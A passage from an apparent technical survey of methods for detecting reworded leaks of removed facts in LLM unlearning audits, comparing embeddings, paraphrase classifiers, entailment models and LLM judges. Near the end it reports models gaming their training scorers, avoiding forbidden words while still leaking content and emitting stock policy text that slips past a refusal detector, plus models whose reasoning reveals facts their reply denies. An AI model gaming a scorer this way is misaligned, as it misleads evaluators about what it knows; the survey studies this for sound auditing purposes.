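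NVIDIA altered the questions of two benchmarks in 13 ways, including swapping letters, paraphrasing, translating and restating the problem in more general terms. For harmless examples it used real questions from other benchmarks in the same field, which are harder to distinguish from altered copies than random pairs are. The judge caught 87.5 percent of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1 percent from the other, and raised one false alarm in 12,763 harmless examples. Without a judge, embeddings caught about half of the altered questions and word matching about a quarter, using cut-offs strict enough to avoid all false alarms.

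The pipeline caught almost all the paraphrases and translations, though detecting the translations depended heavily on the judge. Most of the misses were questions that NVIDIA had cut down or generalised so much that the original was often unrecognisable. These are arguably not copies, so the pipeline's true sensitivity to rewording is probably higher than the overall figures.

The test still has no near misses like Answer B, and the judge's instructions would be wrong for such cases. The instructions count a training problem as contamination if it differs from the test question "only in surface details or numeric values". That makes sense for decontamination, because practising on the same problem with different numbers gives a model an unfair advantage. But in an unlearning audit, a reply with the wrong number does not reveal the fact, so an auditor who used these instructions unchanged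 might wrongly flag Answer B.

Current filters performed poorly in the largest search so far. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with openly published data, for copies of two sets of programming problems. They used an embedding search to find possible copies and Google's Gemini to judge them. They then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed copies, including methods that OpenAI and Anthropic have described for earlier models. No single method removed more than 6.5 percent of the copies.

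That figure depends on a broad definition of a copy. Spiesberger and colleagues count any training problem that would teach a model to solve the test problem. Of the copies of problems from the competition site CodeForces, 63 percent had a different problem statement and shared only the underlying algorithm. About 10 percent were paraphrases in the same language, and under 2 percent were translations into another human language. The result shows that filters based on shared text miss copies of an idea, which are harder to detect than the reworded facts in most unlearning audits.

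In their data, under 1 percent of the matches with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were copies. Above 0.8, between 60 and 85 percent were, so even the strongest matches included many false alarms. In the same study, cosine similarity usually separated rewordings from other texts better than ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, but its matches still need a second check.

The judge also made mistakes when checked against human labels on 190 pairs. It recognised at least 96 percent of the pairs that stated the same problem and wrongly flagged at most 5.5 percent of the others. It did worse when the training text contained the test problem as part of something larger, missing 30 percent of these cases for CodeForces and 16.5 percent for the other set. A judge might similarly miss a removed fact that a reply mentions in passing while answering a broader question.

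Most unlearning audits don't need the search stage. Each reply comes with its reference answer, and even RWKU, with 13,131 probes, is small enough for a judge to read every reply. Filtering the replies with an embedding cut-off first would save little money and could discard leaks the judge would have caught. Embeddings become useful when an auditor has to compare long outputs with a whole book or a large archive and doesn't know which passage the model might be reproducing.

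### Finding every copy before unlearning

The same search is useful before unlearning begins. A developer who wants to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model can filter the relevant texts from the training data or put them in a forget set. Either way, the developer has to find every version of the material, since a model can learn the same thing from a reworded copy.

Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It scored 85.9 percent on the original MMLU questions after training on reworded copies, up from 54.8, and 80.9 percent after training on Chinese translations. They trained it on the questions 16 times, far more exposure than a text would normally get. Spiesberger and colleagues tested more realistic exposure by adding four reworded copies of each of 125 murder-mystery puzzles to a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes, three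 models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on the original puzzles than models trained without the copies.

A miss in the search stage is especially serious for this purpose, because the judge evaluates only the texts that the search retrieves. Searching deeper finds more copies. Only 28 percent of the CodeForces problems had a copy as their closest match, but 76 percent had one among the 100 closest matches in each part of the training data. A developer cannot know in advance how many copies exist, so it makes more sense to keep going down the list until the judge stops finding any than to fix the number of matches to check beforehand.

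Finding translated copies requires either a multilingual embedding model or a search of the source text before it is translated. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training set translated into 36 languages, warns that text matching can miss translated test questions. The dataset's developers therefore filtered the English source documents before translating them, so they only had to match text in one language. This works for translations that a developer produces, but not for those already on the web.

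Removing every text above a similarity cut-off, without a judge, would catch more copies but also delete a lot of harmless text, and it may not remove much more knowledge. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the non-copies most similar to the murder mysteries, its accuracy hardly changed. Puzzles are a special case, however. A text that is only similar to a reference document can still state a hazardous fact in one sentence, so a developer should compare short passages as well as whole documents.

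Computing time also limits this method. Embedding the 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, though this was only 1 percent of the data from Olmo 3's main training phase.

All of these experiments searched for copies of test questions, which are short and self-contained. Hazardous technical knowledge may be spread over several documents, each harmless by itself and none a rewording of another. A search for copies would miss these documents, however good the embeddings or the judge, and a model trained on the remaining data could still combine the information in them.

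## Paraphrase classifiers and entailment models

An embedding model turns each text into numbers separately, so a small but decisive difference, such as 73 seconds versus 37, can get lost before the texts are compared. A paraphrase classifier takes both texts as input together and estimates whether they mean the same thing. An entailment model also takes both together, but estimates whether one must be true if the other is. Entailment is closer to what an auditor wants to know, though most research on detecting reworded text has focused on paraphrase.

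### Training a classifier on labelled pairs

To build a paraphrase classifier, a developer usually starts from a small pretrained language model such as BERT and adds an output layer that gives the probability p that two sentences are paraphrases. The developer then trains it on thousands of sentence pairs that people have labelled. For each pair, training tries to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −log p, if the label is "paraphrase"

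penalty = −log(1 − p), if it is not

Training penalizes the classifier most when it is confident and wrong. After training, the developer picks a cut-off for p, often 0.5. The classifier isn't given a definition of a paraphrase, so it has to learn one from the labels, and the standard datasets use different criteria.

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), from 2005, pairs similar sentences from the web. Two non-specialists judged each pair, and about two thirds of the 1,730 test pairs count as paraphrases. The labels seem lenient. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these pairs. Its answers differed from the labels for 23.6 percent of pairs when they asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", and for 45.9 percent when they asked whether the sentences were "semantically equivalent". Because the stricter question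 led to more disagreement, many of the labelled paraphrases probably differ in some detail, which is a problem for an auditor if that detail is the removed fact.

Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset from the question-and-answer site Quora, counts two questions as paraphrases if they have the same intent, so that one answer would serve both. *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025) still uses it, training a classifier on QQP first and on finer distinctions afterwards. Because QQP contains only questions, a classifier trained on it alone could help an auditor check that a reworded question has the same intent, but there is less reason to trust it on answers.

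PAWS is the strictest of the three. Its developers swapped words within sentences, or translated sentences into another language and back, and had people check the results. A typical non-paraphrase pair would be "the train from York to Leeds" and "the train from Leeds to York". Word overlap is useless on such pairs, so PAWS seems useful for training a classifier for an audit, although its swaps only rearrange existing words and don't introduce a new number, as Answer B does in the shuttle example.

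An auditor would want a classifier trained on many pairs like the shuttle reference and Answer B, where the answer has the right subject but the wrong fact. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026), which is about checking claims against documents, similarly warns that changing a name, quantity, time or negation while rewording a claim may change whether the document still supports it. A retain-only model would be a convenient source of such pairs because it gives plausible wrong answers to the audit's own questions.

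### Ten datasets instead of one

Large language models did little better than chance on a multilingual version of PAWS, and much smaller classifiers trained on PAWS easily outperformed them. Yet on ordinary sentence pairs, the small classifiers labeled many plainly different sentences as paraphrases. These results led Michail and colleagues to build PARAPHRASUS, a benchmark of ten datasets with 43,976 pairs, divided into three challenges.

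Three datasets, including MRPC and the multilingual PAWS, mix paraphrases with other pairs. Another five contain no paraphrases, only pairs that are related to some degree, so any pair a detector flags is a false alarm. The remaining two contain only paraphrases, such as the same sentence written for different reading levels, so any pair a detector does not flag is a miss. This design measures false alarms and misses separately, which few paraphrase benchmarks do.

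| Detector | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on PAWS | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3, asked about "paraphrases" | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3, asked about "the same content" | 1.6% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3, asked about "semantically equivalent" sentences | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The prompt that asked simply about "paraphrases" had the lowest average error, 20.9 percent across the three challenges. Most of that came from the mixed datasets, where the error was 41.5 percent. Changing two words in the prompt cut false alarms to about an eighth and more than tripled the misses, so an auditor who reports only one of these rates can make the same model look strict or lenient.

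With all three prompts, Llama 3 8B missed some surprisingly simple paraphrases, such as "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl", or "looked up the answer" and "looked the answer up". With all three, it also wrongly accepted a pair in which one sentence said that a threat did not come from sleeper cells and the other said that sleeper cells were the only significant threat. The model is weak by today's standards, and the researchers ran a compressed version of it, so these error rates are little evidence of how a current model would perform.

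The results for the small classifier are less dated, because they concern the training data. Michail and colleagues tried to make the classifier less erratic by replacing some of the difficult non-paraphrases in PAWS with random pairs of sentences. Replacing a quarter of them lowered the average error slightly, from 27.5 to 26.3 percent. Replacing three quarters cut misses to 3.2 percent but raised false alarms to 69.1 percent, probably because a classifier whose counterexamples are mostly unrelated pairs learns to accept anything on the same subject. In an audit, that would include almost every reply.

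People also disagree about what a paraphrase is. For one of the mixed datasets, a semantics expert and a student independently labelled 338 pairs of very similar sentences and disagreed on 56. They settled most of these by discussion and labelled 109 pairs as paraphrases. The best detector in the main comparison was wrong on 37.6 percent of the pairs, compared with 32 percent for a detector that labelled every pair as not a paraphrase.

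### Plagiarism detectors and unfamiliar paraphrasing tools

Research on plagiarism gives a better idea of how well detectors work on kinds of rewording that were not in their training data. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on about 200,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, roughly half of them reworded by SpinBot, a commercial tool that disguises copied text by replacing words with synonyms. They then tested the classifiers on new paragraphs from SpinBot and from SpinnerChief, a similar commercial tool. In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) added paraphrases by OpenAI's GPT-3. The classifiers had not been trained on text from SpinnerChief or GPT-3. The table gives F1 scores for Wikipedia paragraphs, for which random guessing scores about 50.

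| Classifier | SpinBot (seen in training) | SpinnerChief (unseen) | GPT-3 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 99.9 | 67.1 | 54.0 |
| RoBERTa | 99.9 | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| BERT | 99.9 | 57.5 | 52.6 |

All three classifiers were nearly perfect on text reworded by SpinBot, the tool they had been trained on, but two of them fell close to chance on text from another synonym tool. They had evidently learned SpinBot's patterns more than anything general about rewording. GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, did best on its own paraphrases, scoring between 64 and 67 depending on document type. People averaged 53 percent accuracy.

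These classifiers would be of no direct use in an audit, however. They detect whether a machine has reworded a paragraph, without comparing it to its source, and an audited model's output is all machine-written, whether or not the model leaks. The warning about training data still applies. An auditor who trains a classifier on paraphrases from one model should expect it to do worse on another model's replies, and has to test it on replies from the kind of model under audit.

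Commercial plagiarism software compares a text with its sources by looking for matching words. In the 2021 study, Turnitin, the market leader, reported 98.7 percent matching text for documents made of copied Wikipedia paragraphs, but only 30.2 percent after SpinBot had reworded them. PlagScan fell from 65.0 to 0.5 percent. PlagScan also did no better than chance on the GPT-3 paraphrases, partly because the researchers had picked paraphrases with little word overlap.

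A more recent test is closer to an audit because the detector gets both texts. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three language models reworded paragraphs from one scientific paper, the organisers planted them in another, and detectors had to find them. Recall here is the share of planted text that a detector found, and precision is the share of flagged text that was planted.

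| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model built for text search | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Word filter, then a trained BERT classifier | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Matching word sequences | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The best detector missed 18 percent of the planted text, and the trained classifier missed 88 percent. Even for the best detector, more than 40 percent of the flagged text had not been planted. False-alarm rates can't be calculated from these figures, because precision also depends on how much of the text was planted.

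The BERT classifier probably scored poorly because of how its input was filtered. To save computing time, the team that entered it first discarded sentence pairs with little word overlap, and Greiner-Petter and colleagues suspect that this filter was too aggressive. An audit could easily repeat the mistake by using ROUGE-L to decide which replies to examine further.

The detectors again did badly on unfamiliar material. The best embedding model's recall fell from 0.82 to 0.45 on an older set of plagiarism cases. That comparison is a little unfair, since the model compared whole paragraphs and the older cases are often shorter. But recall also fell, from 0.57 to 0.03, for an entry that compared sentence-based chunks.

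### Saying the same thing and giving away the fact

Even a classifier that recognised every paraphrase could miss leaks that an auditor needs to find. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two units of language with the same meaning. A reply can leak a fact without having the same meaning as the reference answer, because it may also contain much other information.

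Plagiarism research has a similar problem with summaries, which reproduce only part of their source. *PlagBench* (2024), a collection of 46,500 text pairs, therefore separates summaries from paraphrases and exact copies. The language models tested on it generally had trouble recognising summaries.

Entailment models handle differences in information better than paraphrase classifiers because entailment has a direction. In one of Wahle's examples, "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but not the reverse, because a sick dog need not be a chihuahua. The sentence with more information entails the one with less. In an audit, a reply leaks the fact if it contains at least as much information as the reference answer, so the test should check whether the reply entails the reference.

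An entailment model takes two texts, in order, and gives a probability for each of three labels, with the probabilities adding up to one. Entailment means that the second text must be true if the first is, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral means that it could be either. Developers train these models much like paraphrase classifiers, but on pairs with these three labels.

Two more replies to the question about the shuttle show why direction matters:

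- Answer D: "It was a cold morning in January 1986. A seal in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch."
- Answer E: "The shuttle broke apart after launch."

D gives the time along with other facts. E only repeats what the question already said. A perfect entailment model, told what the question was, would give these results for the five replies:

| | Leaks the fact? | From reply to reference | From reference to reply |
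|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (reworded) | Yes | Entailment | Entailment |
| Answer B (wrong time) | No | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Answer C (German) | Yes | Entailment | Entailment |
| Answer D (long) | Yes | Entailment | Neutral |
| Answer E (vague) | No | Neutral | Entailment |

Requiring entailment in both directions tests for a paraphrase. This catches A and C but misses D, because D includes details about the weather and the seal that are not in the reference answer. Testing only whether the reply entails the reference classifies all five replies correctly. An auditor who reversed the direction would wrongly flag E and miss D.

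Some published scoring rules blur this distinction. *BALAR* (2026) describes a system that asks questions to work out missing information. Its scoring rule has a language model check entailment in both directions, and accepts an answer if at least one direction is an entailment and neither is a contradiction. That makes sense for grading puzzle solutions, where an answer can omit a minor detail and still deserve credit. In an audit, the omitted detail could be the whole secret, and the rule would flag Answer E.

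Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, use a different formula to score answers about the invented TOFU authors in five languages:

score = ½ × [E(reply → reference) + E(reference → reply)] × (1 − C) × (1 − N)

E is the probability of entailment in the direction shown, while C and N are the probabilities of contradiction and neutral from reply to reference. For Answer E, N might be 0.97 and C 0.01. The last factor is then 0.03, so the score is close to zero whatever the other terms are. The formula therefore handles vague replies correctly, and it should do the same with most refusals.

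Long replies score lower. For Answer D, suppose entailment is 0.95 from reply to reference and 0.05 from reference to reply, with C at 0.01 and N at 0.04. The score is 0.50 × 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.48. Answer D fully discloses the fact but gets half the score of a short paraphrase, and a cut-off of 0.5 would miss it. This probably had little effect on the study, because TOFU answers are so short. For a model that tends to reply at length, an auditor should drop the term for entailment from reference to reply.

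One-way entailment can miss partial leaks when the reference answer contains several facts. If the reference gives both parents' jobs and the reply gives only the father's, the reply does not entail the reference, so the model should label the pair neutral. The auditor will miss the leak unless they split the reference into single facts and test each one.

Entailment holds between statements, so very short answers such as "Norbert" or "73 seconds" need to be turned into statements first. The auditor can do this by combining the question with the answer, as in "Hagrid's dragon is called Norbert", for both the reference and the reply.

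### How often entailment models are wrong

Xiang and colleagues checked their entailment model, a version of the multilingual network XLM-RoBERTa, against human readers on 50 TOFU answers per language. Its results matched the readers' judgments 89.0 percent of the time on average, ranging from 85.0 percent in Russian to 93.3 percent in Chinese. With so few answers per language, that range could be largely due to chance. In English, Chinese and German, ROUGE-L matched the readers' judgments only 62 to 68 percent of the time, while a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5 matched them 94 to 96 percent of the time.

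The gap between entailment and ROUGE-L is too large to be sampling error, and it is good evidence for preferring entailment to word overlap. But the researchers report only overall agreement, so we can't tell whether the remaining 11 percent were mostly misses or mostly false alarms, which matters more for an audit than the total. The agreement figure also comes from simple statements about writers, such as where they were born or which genre they write in, and other material is harder in several ways.

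To see that Answer A entails the reference, a model has to work out that one minute and thirteen seconds is 73 seconds. *Toten* (2026), a system for handling physical quantities in Portuguese, mentions that researchers treat this as a separate problem called quantity entailment. The study that reported the 89 percent figure has no separate result for answers with converted units, so the figure does not show how well the model handles them.

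Scoring software can also fail when the notation changes. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) gave language models the same quantities in different forms. A strict automatic parser recorded 4,250 cases in which a model succeeded with the usual notation but failed with scientific notation. Most of these cases proved recoverable on closer inspection, which suggests that many of the failures came from the parser rather than the model.

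An auditor can avoid most of the arithmetic by converting times, distances and amounts to a standard unit for each before the comparison. The auditor can also add a second reference answer with "one minute and thirteen seconds", as with ROUGE-L. Here Answer B should not cause a false alarm, because it contradicts both reference answers.

Converted numbers may not be very common in practice. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* that language models rarely alter numbers when they paraphrase scientific papers, and they built a simple detector that looks for matching numbers. A developer who wanted to get past an audit could still train a model to convert units, so a careful auditor would cover this case.

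XLM-RoBERTa and similar models process about 512 tokens at a time, and software usually cuts off the rest. If the reply and the reference together are longer than that, a fact near the end of the reply may never reach the model.

As with embeddings, the remedy is to compare smaller pieces, here one sentence of the reply at a time. The 2026 competition gives some support for this. Teams had to search a collection of 100,000 papers for the sources of 200 machine-written articles. The winning team searched with one sentence at a time because this worked better than using up to ten sentences or the whole article. On average, its ten best matches for an article included 85 percent of the true sources. This was a search task without an entailment model, so the result may not fully carry over.

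Splitting also removes context. A reader given only "It broke apart 73 seconds later" cannot tell what broke apart or what happened before. Adding the question and the previous sentence to each test should solve most such cases.

Two words can be interchangeable in everyday English but not in a technical field. In one example from the 2021 plagiarism study, SpinBot changed "operator algebras" to "administrator algebras" and "quantum field theory" to "quantum field hypothesis". A model trained on everyday sentences might well accept "hypothesis" as a substitute for "theory", which would cause false alarms. It might also fail to recognise two technical names for the same thing, which would cause misses.

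Agreement of 89 percent on the lives of invented authors is very weak evidence of accuracy on biology or computer security. This is a serious gap for audits of hazardous technical knowledge. An auditor would need to have specialists label a few hundred replies from the field in question, then measure both error rates on them. Entailment models are small enough to run on the auditor's own computer, which is a practical advantage when the material is sensitive.

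A hedged reply such as "Some sources say 73 seconds, but I can't confirm that" reveals the fact but does not entail the reference answer, because the reply could be true even if the sources were wrong. A list of guesses that includes the right time has the same problem. An entailment model is correct to label these replies neutral, but the audit then misses a possible leak. Testing each sentence separately doesn't help when the fact and the hedge are in the same sentence. A standard entailment model takes only the two texts as input, but a judge that takes written instructions can be told to flag any reply that mentions the right time.

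## Language models as judges, answer by answer and fact by fact

An auditor can tell an LLM judge in plain words what counts as a leak, including hedged replies and lists of guesses. But the verdict then depends on how the auditor words the instructions, so auditors need to check the judge's verdicts against human judgments before relying on them.

### What the judge reads and what it decides

A judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply. It needs the question to interpret a reply such as "73", and the reference answer because it would otherwise have to rely on its own knowledge, which may be wrong or may not cover an invented author.

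The rest of the prompt is the rubric, the rules for reaching a verdict. Singh and colleagues give Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, the reply and the reference answer, and ask whether the reply matches the reference answer, yes or no. The judge checks that every key detail is present, especially names, dates and numbers. If a model declines to answer but mentions the key name, the reply still counts as correct, which in an audit means a leak. The paper's test questions include the one about Challenger, with "73s" as the reference answer. A judge that applied these rules perfectly would flag Answers A, C and D and pass B and E.

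Other rubrics grade replies on a scale. *Leak@k* (2025), which tests unlearned models while sampling their replies at random, scores replies to WMDP questions from 1 to 3. A reply gets 3 if it explicitly supports the correct answer, 2 if it offers relevant knowledge without directly supporting that answer, and 1 if it is uninformative or off topic.

A judge can also apply several labels to the same answer. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) use six, any of which can occur together. Two of them separate lexical leakage, where the removed wording comes back, from semantic leakage, where only the content does. The others cover helpfulness on the question itself, helpfulness on the broader topic, refusal, and drifting into another language. These labels need careful reading because "refusal" includes steering away from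 the topic of the question, so an answer can count as both a refusal and helpful on the broader topic. For one group of 3-billion-parameter models, the median refusal rate was 82.5 percent and the median rate of helpful answers on the broader topic was 98.3 percent.

Yes-or-no verdicts are easy to count and to compare with a person's, but if a "yes" requires every key piece of information, they miss partial leaks, as one-way entailment does. Graded verdicts record partial leaks, but graders have to agree on what "partial" means, and somebody still has to choose a cut-off. With the cut-off Gupta and colleagues chose, the verdicts matched a human reader's in only seven of ten cases.

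Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *REDaCT* (2026), a study of unlearning in such models, has a judge rate how much the reasoning "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the forgotten answer. A model might write in its reasoning that the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, then reply that it doesn't know. A judge that reads only the final reply would pass the model, so an auditor who can see the reasoning should grade it too.

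### Six people, 360 replies and a visible verdict

To test their judge, Singh and colleagues took 360 replies to randomly chosen questions about material that models were supposed to forget. Six people read each question with its reference answer, the model's reply and the judge's verdict, and said whether the verdict was right. The researchers then compared the judge and ROUGE-L with the human verdicts, trying every possible cut-off for ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L agreed poorly with people, while the judge's result was nearly perfect.

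The study's best-known figure, 96.7 percent, is the share of replies on which all six people gave the same verdict. It measures agreement among those people, not the judge's accuracy.

The six also saw the judge's verdict before they gave their own. People who check hundreds of short items tend to accept an answer they have already seen, and all six saw the same one. That would raise their agreement with both the judge and one another, so their near-unanimity doesn't rule out this bias. It would also make ROUGE-L look a little worse than it is, because both detectors were scored against the same human verdicts.

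The effect was probably modest, because the reference answers are single words or short phrases and the researchers cut off replies at 50 tokens, which left little room for doubt. But this also makes the test easy. The nine models in the main comparison, including the original, revealed about 18 percent of the facts on average, even counting every fact that any of many phrasings of a question drew out. If the sample came evenly from these models, a judge that always answered no would have been right at least four times in five. High overall agreement on such a sample is weak evidence about how many leaks the judge misses.

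In a cleaner check, people would grade a sample with roughly as many leaks as harmless replies before seeing the judge's verdicts.

### How much the ranking changed

Singh and colleagues report that their evaluation ranks unlearning methods differently from ROUGE on RWKU, the test set about famous people, but the differences are small. On direct questions, their own method, JensUn, rises from second place to first, swapping with an older method, GradDiff. On fill-in-the-blank sentences, NPO drops from a tie for third place to fourth. The rest of the six methods keep their places.

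The comparison also changes two things at once. The new evaluation replaces ROUGE with the judge, and it counts a fact as remembered if the model states it in response to any of several phrasings of the question. Other figures in the paper let us separate the two effects for four of the methods. The table gives scores out of 100 on direct questions, where lower scores mean more forgetting.

| Method | ROUGE | Judge, original questions | Judge, worst case over many phrasings |
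|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 28.2 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 22.3 | 24.4 | 50.4 |
| GradAscent | 34.6 | 40.5 | 68.7 |

With the judge alone, DPO falls behind NPO, but the extra phrasings put it ahead again. Gaps of a few points between methods may be chance, so the scores themselves matter more than these changes in order. According to the judge, the DPO model revealed about 28 percent of the answers, well above its ROUGE score of 19.6, and that difference would matter to a developer deciding whether to release the model. Still, for every method in the table, the extra phrasings raised the scores far more than the judge did.

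Rewording the judge's instructions left the results unchanged, and switching to a newer Gemini model moved them by at most one point. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the prompt's wording, but it is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, since two models from the same family are likely to make similar mistakes. Other researchers have begun to adopt the approach. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) follows it to evaluate a method that concentrates unlearning on particular words.

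### Splitting the reference into single facts

As with entailment models, the auditor handles partial leaks by splitting the reference answer into atomic facts, which are claims too small to divide usefully. The judge then marks each fact as not disclosed, partly disclosed or fully disclosed.

Suppose the reference answer is "The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch because cold weather had stiffened a seal in the right booster", and the model's answer is "It was lost a little over a minute into the flight, when a seal in the right booster failed".

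| Atomic fact | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch | Partial |
| A seal in the right booster failed | Full |
| Cold weather had stiffened the seal | None |

A yes-or-no judge that required every key fact before flagging a leak would pass this reply, although the reply reveals the faulty part and roughly when the shuttle was lost.

Splitting an answer into facts also forces the auditor to decide which facts are secret. "The shuttle broke apart" doesn't count because it is already in the question. Yüce and colleagues make a similar distinction within the forget set, separating words that carry the targeted information, such as names, dates and quantities, from words that belong to ordinary sentence structure and would appear in any model's output.

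In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) use this kind of grading to study how unlearning carries over between languages. Their judge is Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and its prompt includes definitions, decision rules and worked examples. The judge flags gibberish and answers in the wrong language separately, so a garbled reply that gives away a fact still counts as a disclosure. The researchers report both "full leakage", the share of replies that fully disclose every atomic fact, and "any disclosure", the share that at least partly disclose one or more.

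An audit's result can depend on which of the two rates it uses. With the researchers' own method for choosing which languages to unlearn in, a Llama model had a full-leakage rate of 25.7 percent and an any-disclosure rate of 50.3 percent. Reporting only the first figure would omit about half of the replies that disclosed something.

To check the judge, Skow and colleagues had one person grade 192 facts about TOFU authors without seeing its verdicts. The replies came from small Llama models with one billion parameters. Besides plain agreement, the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

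kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two graders each flag 10 percent of replies, they would agree on 82 percent of replies by chance, so an observed agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of only 0.44.

| Verdict compared | Agreement | Kappa | Judge's rate minus the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
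| None, partial or full, for each fact | 81.8% | 0.64 | |
| Full leakage | 94.7% | 0.86 | −4.1 points |
| Any disclosure | 88.6% | 0.77 | −11.4 points |

The judge was good at recognising complete leaks and much worse at recognising partial ones. The judge and the person disagreed about whether there was any disclosure in 11.4 percent of cases, and the judge's disclosure rate was also 11.4 points lower than the person's. So practically every disagreement was a disclosure that the person found and the judge missed. The kappa implies that the person found some disclosure in roughly half to two thirds of cases, so the judge missed around one in five of those disclosures.

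The figures are uncertain because the sample has only 120 answers. The 95 percent interval for the 11.4-point gap runs from 6.2 to 17.9 points, so the judge almost certainly undercounted disclosures, but the interval for full leakage just includes zero. The sample was also harder than usual. The Qwen judge and a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had disagreed on half of the sampled answers but on only 8.8 percent of the full set, so the Qwen judge probably does better on ordinary answers. Only one person graded the sample, so some of the disagreements between the judge and the human grader may be the grader's mistakes, especially over what counts as partial.

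Even so, a judge that misses partial disclosures is a problem for an audit because it makes unlearning look more complete than it is. The any-disclosure rate of 50.3 percent is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. An auditor can correct for this error, but only after measuring it on similar replies.

### Comparing judges with one another

Human checks are slow, so many researchers compare one judge with another. In *REDaCT*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4o each sorted the same 100 replies into four categories and agreed on 94.

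*GRACE* (2026), which tests a way of choosing a smaller set of examples for unlearning, found less agreement among three judges, DeepSeek V4-Flash, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but also works with more than two graders and with graded scores. Alpha was 0.73 for whether a reply was coherent, 0.66 for whether it leaked the answer, and 0.45 for a vaguer criterion called "deviation quality". The verdict of an audit that used just one of these judges could therefore depend on which one it used.

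Two judges can agree and still be wrong, since both may miss the same kind of partial leak. Low agreement is more informative because it shows that at least one judge is making mistakes.

Averages can also hide a judge's errors. *MLUBench* (2026), a test of repeated unlearning in models that handle both images and text, compares GPT-4o's scores with those of two doctoral students who followed the same instructions and settled their differences by discussion. Across ten results, the average difference between judge and students was only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The typical gap was 0.03, and the largest was 0.07, where the judge gave 0.380 and the students 0.450. *MLUBench* calls the two sets of scores highly consistent, which is fair for comparing methods that differ widely. But one model received 0.070 from the judge and 0.010 from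 the students, so an audit that allowed a leak rate of 5 percent would fail it on the judge's score and pass it on the students'.

### Training a model against a judge

A developer can use a judge during unlearning as well as afterwards. Balbastre and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning. A model writes several replies to a question, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The researchers tried several scorers on Qwen2.5 models, then had a separate judge examine replies to questions held back from training.

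When the scorer rewarded replies for avoiding a list of forbidden words, the 7-billion-parameter models learned to avoid the words more than the content. The separate judge found semantic leakage in half of the replies for the median target, compared with 1.7 percent when an LLM judge replaced the word-list scorer.

Models can exploit other scorers too. One scorer checked for forbidden words and penalised refusals. Some models trained on it produced stock text about AI policy, which answered nothing but was not flagged by the refusal detector. An LLM judge also has gaps, and a developer who trains against the auditor's judge may find them by accident. The auditor should therefore use a different judge from the developer's, preferably from a different model family, and keep its instructions private until the audit is over.

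### Events and characters in long texts

Atomic facts work well when the reference answer is a sentence or two, but for a novel an auditor needs a shorter list of what matters. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of events and characters, because US courts can treat copying a plot or its characters as infringement even when the wording differs.

The researchers took study-guide summaries of 118 copyrighted novels and had GPT-4 pick out about twenty key events from each. They then gave a model the beginning of a story based on one of these events and asked it to write an original story. A smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, judged whether each event on the list occurred in the new story, and a story with more than five matching events counted as copied. The researchers also searched for exact character names, ignored any that the prompt had supplied, and flagged stories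 with more than three.

People checked a sample of these matches. The character search was nearly always right. The event matcher found 87 percent of the events that people found, but only 68 percent of its matches were correct. These figures and its overall accuracy of 89 percent imply a specificity of about 90 percent, so a story with none of the 19 or so listed events would get about two false matches on average. The threshold of more than five allows for this, but a single matched event is poor evidence that a model has reproduced anything.

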